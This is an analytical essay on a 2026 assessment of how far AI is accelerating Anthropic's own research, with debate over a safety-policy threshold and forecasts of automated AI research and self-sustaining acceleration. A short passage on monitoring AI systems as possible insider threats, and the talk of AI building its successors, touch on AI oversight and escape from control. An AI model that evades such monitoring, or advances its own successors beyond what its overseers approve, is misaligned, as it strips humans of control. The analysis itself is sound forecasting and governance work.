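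Suppose a company's training compute grows 4x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. The product of the two, often called effective compute, then grows 12x a year. On an index like the ECI, where ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points, the company gains about 16 points a year. To gain points twice as fast, it would need effective compute to grow 144x (12 × 12) a year. Efficiency would have to grow 36x a year if training compute still grew 4x, or training compute would have to grow 48x a year if efficiency still grew 3x.

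Doubling the pace on such an index therefore means a very large change in the underlying research. The example also shows why benchmark scores alone can't identify the cause. That requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which companies mostly keep secret. Even with that information, faster growth in efficiency might not be due to AI, because more researchers, more machines for experiments, or one unusually good discovery would also raise it.

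Scores also lag behind research. A model finished in October reflects research from the months before, so measuring past models can miss an acceleration that has just begun.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and the benchmark scores of its internal models. METR also interviewed staff and saw the company's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. The scores covered four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three recent ones. The Indian Express reports that the recent models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

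METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It has still criticised the company publicly. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it has since said that the August report understated the pace of progress.

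In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space and roughly the access its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that under this separate arrangement METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The eleven-week assessment had stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to remove anything that wasn't already public.

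### The estimate of 1.9x

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the index. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Substantial disagreement remained within the team, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. METR had reason to expect less acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. A clear acceleration would normally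 require an unusual increase in some other input.

Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Almost every version still gave a figure around 2x. These checks make it less likely that one odd model or test produced the result, but they help less with problems that all the versions share.

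One shared problem is the baseline. The estimate is a ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR lists a possibly low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high. For example, if a company used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the latest year, its acceleration is 1.9x. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and 13 points would have been normal, progress is only about 1.5 times the normal pace. If METR chose October 2025 as the break because the scores seemed to bend there, the interval is also somewhat too narrow, since most series of this length show some bend by chance.

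Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the invented example, roughly 5 of the latest 19 points would come from the jump and the other 14 from a faster trend.

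Ord's correction is reasonable if nothing similar happened during the baseline period. If the earlier years also contained a jump or two from larger runs, removing only the latest one would make the acceleration look too small. Mowshowitz argues that a single step no longer fits the chart once it includes the unreleased models, which continue along the steeper line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris instead points out that METR never based its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish.

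The index has weaknesses, some of which Anthropic described when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that model's system card, most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is less certain than those of weaker models. Different reasonable choices of benchmarks also give different results, and few tests or models link Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones. Later models are stronger still, so their scores are presumably even less certain, and these are the models on which the estimate most needs good data.

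The AECI also consists of tasks a computer can check. Agents have done much better on such tasks than on open-ended research, so the doubling may not extend to the rest of AI's abilities. But an index of ordinary test questions could also easily miss some progress. METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI has recently begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

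### Crediting the extra speed to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has grown, but it was also growing before October 2025, and steady growth can't make progress speed up. For compute to explain the invented company's acceleration, its compute growth would have had to jump from 4x to 48x a year. METR could check for a jump like this because it saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training. Its full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better methods.

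METR attributes the faster improvement in methods or data to AI, which it says accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public version gives little of the reasoning, and Infobae reports that METR considers the number very uncertain.

Some of the argument is still visible. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for a year. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up work in their areas considerably, partly by letting them try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. One said people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." The timing also fits, since the line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

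This evidence is not enough to reach 80%. Claude's coding improved at about the right time to explain the speedup, but much else changed at the fast-growing company that year, including its staff and its supply of chips for experiments. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic has also come to attribute more of the speedup to AI. In April, it attributed the upward bend in its scores to advances by human researchers. By August, it was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it called its models "a key factor" in the faster trends continuing.

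If the 80% means a share of the extra speed, the implied research speedup is well below 2x. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, so progress would run at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would therefore make progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. With Ord's 1.4x and the same share, the figure would be about 1.3x.

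Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls in October, averaging around 12x with the best internal model. That was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. The earlier polls at Anthropic had similar problems.

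METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Staff told METR that most of the speedup comes from people using AI as an assistant. They also saw early signs of AI contributing more independently in several parts of training, and METR expects such contributions to matter more soon. If this is right, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled while people still direct the central work, so a company can speed up its research a lot well before full automation, as METR warned in May.

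METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no convincing sign that compute, data or a lack of better methods would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing parts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

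Readers can see the AECI result and a summary of METR's conclusions, but not the forecasts for future models, how METR arrived at the 80% share, or why it found no major bottlenecks. They therefore have very little evidence to examine beyond the AECI result, and even if they accept that result, they have to take the explanation of its cause largely on trust.

According to Rodriguez, METR says the secret evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This gives the doubling some support, since METR has no obvious wish to exaggerate how fast a company that gives it access is progressing. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

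Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day the report came out. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

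His second reason for the redactions is serious. If METR is right about the risk, a public account of what works best would spread it. But this argument doesn't justify withholding the full report from people who could keep it confidential, such as a government agency. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Why the public index looks steady

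Epoch AI's public index tracks the best score by any company's released models. By Epoch's figures, that score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the pace did not visibly double after October 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found an acceleration, but apparently an earlier one. The researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, an accelerating trend predicted better than a steady one. The researchers attribute the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, one of the first, came out in 2024, so this change began well inside the period that METR uses as its slow baseline.

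The public trend and METR's estimate can both be right, partly because they cover different models. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. They also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7x, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9x, which includes newer models.

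They also cover different companies. Suppose the best public score rises steadily by 15 points a year. A company starts level with the leader, gains 10 points a year for 18 months and falls 7.5 points behind. It then gains 20 points in a year, which leaves it 2.5 points behind. Its pace has doubled, but the trend in the best public score hasn't changed, because other companies held the lead the whole time.

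METR's data do not rule out this explanation. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the point with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

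A company that is behind can borrow others' methods, so its progress should slow once it catches up. Rodriguez says Anthropic's unreleased models are better than any the public has seen, and METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen further. This is hard to explain by catching up alone. But its rivals may also have had much better models in private, in which case Anthropic may not have been in the lead.

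Totals across companies can mislead in the opposite way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. The total grows faster as the faster-growing company makes up more of it, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

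No outside group has published a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but his remark can't be compared with METR's estimate. So it is unclear whether progress across the frontier has sped up since late 2025, and if it hasn't, whether that is because Anthropic is unusual or because public models are behind private ones.

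### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, calculated how much faster researchers would have to improve methods to explain the doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) splits progress between training compute and better methods, as in the example of the invented company above. Training compute didn't speed up, so methods had to account for the whole increase. She estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is the range that follows if training compute used to provide between a third and a half of all progress. If it provided half, for instance, methods would have to go from 0.5 to 1.5 units of progress a year for the total to go from 1 to 2.

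She widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the labor exponent is one half, so researcher uplift has to be the square of that range, or 4x to 9x.

Cotra's last step raises her estimate again, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement then takes more work. Before AI, steady hiring added roughly enough labor to keep the pace constant. Sustaining a doubled pace requires total labor to grow faster, and since hiring hasn't sped up, AI's contribution has to keep growing. She therefore guesses that uplift is now about 10x, though she says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

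She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x that staff report. The match is weak support for either number, because the 12x probably describes speed on the tasks people now do with AI, and the 10x is a guess at something else. The two corrections that earlier reduced Mythos Preview's 4x to between 1.2x and 1.8x would reduce 12x to between 3.6x and 5.4x. By Greenblatt's rule, overall progress would then be 1.7 to 2 times as fast. So even when heavily discounted, the polls are roughly consistent with METR's estimate.

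METR's 80% share also leads to a smaller number than Cotra's. If progress would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, AI has to make research about 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast to bring the total to 2x, again assuming that training compute provided a third to a half of earlier progress. By Greenblatt's rule, that requires an uplift of 3x to 4x. The rule doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift required is higher, though not necessarily as high as 10x.

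Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong. His exponents might still be about right, since his low forecast could have come from underestimating uplift. In the spring he had guessed an uplift of 1.55x for Mythos Preview, which his rule converts to a research acceleration of just under 1.3x. Either uplift rose very quickly over the summer, or that guess was too low.

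### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it, one of which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to being able to do this.

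The other way for Anthropic to meet the threshold is to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate. The baseline takes into account both the progress the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. The policy warns that doubling progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

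Anthropic's position changed a good deal over 2026:

| Date | Document | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | Faster gains, because of human research |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Acceleration of at least 1.5x |
| By early November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration of 1.7x |
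| November 2 | Amended share prospectus | Threshold may be met imminently |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Threshold met |

In the August report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show.

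METR reviewed this part of the August report alongside the private version and calculated that the private figures imply an acceleration of 1.97x. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3x. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking it hadn't.

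Cotra argued on November 6 that the threshold had already been crossed. She reads the policy as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the reason. METR's report seems to her to show that both conditions are met.

The second part is easier to accept, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A share well below METR's 80% estimate would be enough. It is less clear whether progress has doubled. METR's best estimate from the index is 1.9x, with an interval that extends well to either side of 2x. That estimate also compares the past year with the average of an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest extended progress without AI. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period exceeded that average, the ratio relevant to the threshold is lower than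 1.9x. Careful readers of the public evidence on existing models could disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

The November 10 filing avoids this problem by relying on forecasts. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on observations of current models. This is consistent with the Mythos 5.2 card, which judged a single model. Using forecasts also makes sense because, according to the filing, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores prove an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. On November 2, Anthropic had added that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

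However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to examine than a test score. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts, but Anthropic removed them from the public assessment. The filing is also a prospectus, and companies tend to disclose risks generously when they sell shares because investors can sue over omitted ones. The statement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same words would be in a technical report, though a company is unlikely to invent an acceleration that obliges it to tighten its own safety measures.

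Those measures include recording all critical activity in AI development and using AI to look for dangerous behavior by insiders, both humans and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

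On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without people, but may be able to in the near future.

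The delay will make the output test harder to interpret in 2027. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly next year, that could be because research acceleration is lower or because the training run came later. To tell the two apart, METR or another evaluator would need the dates and compute of each run, and would need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

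## How far off full automation appears to be

Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research run from early 2027 to the late 2040s. Some of the spread comes from forecasters meaning different things by "take over". Much of the rest comes from disagreement about whether the present speedup will lead to faster and faster progress, as better models help build still better ones. A calculation from September 2026 found that the effect would have to be almost twice as strong for that to happen. But the calculation relies on several guesses, and a plausible change to one of them reverses the result.

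### When acceleration sustains itself

Better training methods produce more capable models, which get more research done, and that research leads to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if this loop can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

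Which effect wins depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency a company eventually gains from more research effort. Research effort combines people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. The other two elasticities describe how much research effort rises when models get more capable, and how much more capable models get when methods improve.

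Suppose the product is 0.5, and a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%. Their discoveries lead to better models, which add another 5% to research effort, then 2.5%, and so on until the gains fade. If the product were 1.2, the later rounds would add 12%, then 14.4%, and progress would keep accelerating without any more hiring.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. Efficiency then grows steadily only if research effort grows just as fast. Epoch's data imply that about 15% more efficiency adds one ECI point, so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% to keep the pace from falling:

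1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The 6.5 measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency, counting each hundredth of an ECI point as 1% more capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues spread the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff later reported for Claude Mythos Preview over those 16 points, which gives about 9% per point (the 16th root of 4 is 1.09). They think 4x is very likely an overestimate, which would make the gain per point even lower.

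Even if the 4x figure is accurate, it measures people's productivity, and people are only part of research effort. We redid the calculation with the 4x applied to labor alone, which Cunningham and colleagues did not do. With a labor exponent of 0.55, research effort rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1, and each of the 16 points adds about 5%. The loop would then have to be about three times as strong to sustain itself, compared with 1.8 times on the original figures.

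### How much of the calculation is guesswork

The return to research is one of the guesses. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, but also cite one of 10x. If efficiency grew 10x a year while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% figure would then be above the threshold, but our 5% would still be below it.

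The estimate that research effort grows 3x a year could also be too low, which would push the threshold the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this is making research effort grow faster than 3x a year, companies are getting less efficiency from each unit of effort than the calculation assumes.

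No one has directly measured how much research effort rises with each ECI point, either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from spending. Older studies imply that one more point has the same effect as running roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend sensibly, a point raises total research effort by that percentage times the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. For a point to raise effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least half. No company has published its share, and Cunningham and colleagues think companies probably still spend little on running AI compared with what they spend on people and experiments.

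A more serious problem is that the 9% is an average over a period when AI became much more useful. As a hypothetical example, if uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19%, well above the threshold. If the gain applied only to labor, each would have added 10%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect of each point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

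The calculation also leaves out the effect of revenue. More capable models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and this makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out partly because it works more slowly.

They published on September 15, 2026, seven weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment reports that uplift in staff polls doubled within a few months, to 12x, though it doesn't measure the loop's strength. If the polls are right, the doubling meets the 15% threshold as long as the newer model is at most about five ECI points better than the older one, or under three points better if the uplift applies to labor alone. Even the public frontier gains three or four points in a season. So the threshold might have been met under the five-point limit, but probably not under the three-point one, and the polls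 are weak evidence for either.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra extrapolates from the doubled pace at Anthropic and the roughly 10x uplift she thinks it required. She compares that uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

She then reasons that the next models will speed up researchers even more, so the models after those will arrive sooner. Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

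This conclusion depends on the speedup continuing to compound. Anthropic now takes about six months to make what used to be a year's progress. If each further year's worth of progress took half as long as the one before, ten years' worth would take 12 months. If each took 10% less time, ten years' worth would take a little over three years. If the pace stayed doubled, it would take five years.

METR's public estimate can't show which of these is closest, because it compares average progress in two periods, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

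By Cotra's argument, uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at double its old pace. The past year's rise in uplift may therefore have mostly maintained that pace rather than increased it. Anthropic's staff and computing power also kept growing, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop could keep going without that growth.

### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project, known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a forecasting method that needs only three numbers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for code. They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help.

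Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. We varied his inputs one at a time to see which matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
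|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |

A large mistake about present uplift moves the date by a year, but a mistake about the doubling time can move it by more. Unfortunately, the doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who feel that growth has been slower.

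Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff probably overestimate AI's help, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the overestimate has been growing. That holds for uplift itself but not for uplift minus one. If staff always overstated their productivity by a factor of 1.5, the true values would be 0.83x and 2.7x. Uplift minus one would then start below zero, and repeated doubling can't turn a negative number into 19. A smaller correction would leave a tiny positive starting value and make growth look faster than the surveys suggest. I wouldn't put much weight on any doubling time that starts from an uplift so close to 1x.

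The method avoids a problem with time horizons, which is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project has also used time horizons and, separately, company revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, and all three methods gave similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, though agreement between separate groups would be more so.

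### The November revision

The August forecasts for the Automated Coder combined the three methods. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was in 2070, meaning he saw about a 10% chance of it taking even longer. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

Less than three months later, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an even more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This milestone, which they call the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

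They derive from METR's figures that AI now speeds up progress by about 1.7x, then extrapolate in several ways. A straight line through the recent pace of progress and the trend in Anthropic's records of how much work Claude leads both give a date in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running their full model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x by November 2026. The date is later if the runs must also show a speedup of only 1.2x in May.

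The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, a 1.7x speedup by November had less than a 4% chance in the August model. Keeping only the runs that reached that speedup selects for the model's more extreme assumptions. If the model was wrong for some other reason, those assumptions may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on why it had failed.

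The group's forecasts had also been moving all year. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to around 75%. At 65%, they calculated, the scenario would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet by November, they read METR's estimate as putting AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be right, because benchmarks can lag a forecast while AI helps researchers more than the forecast predicted, but METR's estimate may also be too high.

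In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. I think his caution about 2027 is better supported than the group's new forecast, which was revised mainly because of one assessment of one company. The METR staff who made that assessment would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x.

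### The case for a slower path

Naam argues that forecasters are extrapolating from benchmarks even though they now have data on real work, and that this data shows far shorter 80% time horizons. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates these horizons more than a hundredfold.

If time horizons on real work are growing as fast as those on benchmarks, a gap of this kind delays automation by less than its size suggests. The 33-fold gap that Naam finds at OpenAI is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach any given level on real work about 20 months after it did on benchmarks. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly.

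His more important claim is that real horizons are growing much more slowly. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. If that continues, it will be years before AI can work unsupervised. But four months is a short period, the mix of tasks may have changed, and OpenAI's 50% horizons appear to have grown almost as fast as METR's.

Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, Cotra's extrapolation and the November revision both start from a number that is too high.

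His time horizon data are weaker evidence against these two forecasts than against *AI 2027*, because neither depends much on time horizons. A researcher can get a lot of help from an agent that needs checking every 15 minutes. The data still suggest that replacing the researcher will be harder than speeding her up, and a forecast of full automation has to assume that companies can do both.

### Different endpoints

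Anthropic's forecast is the most ambitious of the company forecasts. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives reasons to doubt this. The early end of that range has arrived, and Anthropic's chief executive says that AI can't yet build its successor without people. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has a narrower goal and aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

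Surveys usually cover even broader abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Rewording the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is also too old to reflect anything that happened at Anthropic in 2026.

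| Source | Endpoint | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
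| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast | 20% and 8% by 2029 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median of 2047 |

Cunningham and colleagues report the Clark and August 2025 figures. The August 2025 forecast is the only one in the table about the pace of progress, and it does not require AI to replace anyone. The tripling it considers is well above the doubling that METR now estimates, so the panel has not yet been proved wrong.

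### Automation without acceleration, and the reverse

Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration could arrive years apart. AI research could become automatable while progress stays at its old pace, if the AI systems doing it cost as much as the people they replace and the problems keep getting harder. New methods might also help only in larger training runs, in which case better research would make little difference until companies had enough compute for those runs.

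Acceleration could come before full automation if AI remained an assistant. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires human labor to stop growing, but people can still be essential. A company with a fixed staff would meet it if each ECI point raised research effort by 15%, even if people still chose every experiment. Such an acceleration might stall because of the work people still had to do. Or it might be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimizing code and other tasks whose results can be checked, while its broader abilities grow at the usual pace.

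*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that full automation would probably set off a self-sustaining acceleration. In its model, the return to research is above 1, meaning that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. Systems that could do all the research might then lead to dramatically more capable ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Cunningham and colleagues set the return at exactly 1, which makes this acceleration less likely. But their own estimates for algorithmic efficiency range from below 1 to above it, so the data don't strongly support either position.

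### Telling the fast view from the slow one

If the fast view is right, Anthropic's pace will keep rising through 2027, whereas on the slow view it will level off or drop back. Evaluators would need to allow for Anthropic's delayed training run. They would also need to know how quickly staff, data and compute for experiments grew, to check whether Imas and Garicano's explanation still holds.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomized trial of the productivity gains from a more capable model, which could measure the strength of the loop more directly. A company could run one by giving a new model to some research teams a few weeks before the others. At the 15% threshold, a model three points better should raise research output by about half. A gain that large would be fairly easy to detect, and a gain of only 5% or 10% would count strongly against the fast view.

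Measuring reliability on real work is the best test of Naam's argument. OpenAI could give each new model the same set of tasks from its researchers' work to see whether 80% horizons are growing slowly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has said that reliability matters more to him than cost. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, Cotra asks him whether he would change his mind if an agent could reliably do something like plan a wedding, but too slowly and expensively to sell. He says this would be "super convincing", but that he has seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could achieve it.

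New ideas from agents would be stronger evidence of full automation than faster work. If agents matched human inventions they had never seen, which they failed to do on InnovationEval, the case for 2027 or 2028 would be much stronger. If people still supply nearly all the central ideas behind the models released in late 2027, the November forecasts will have been too early, no matter how much code agents write.

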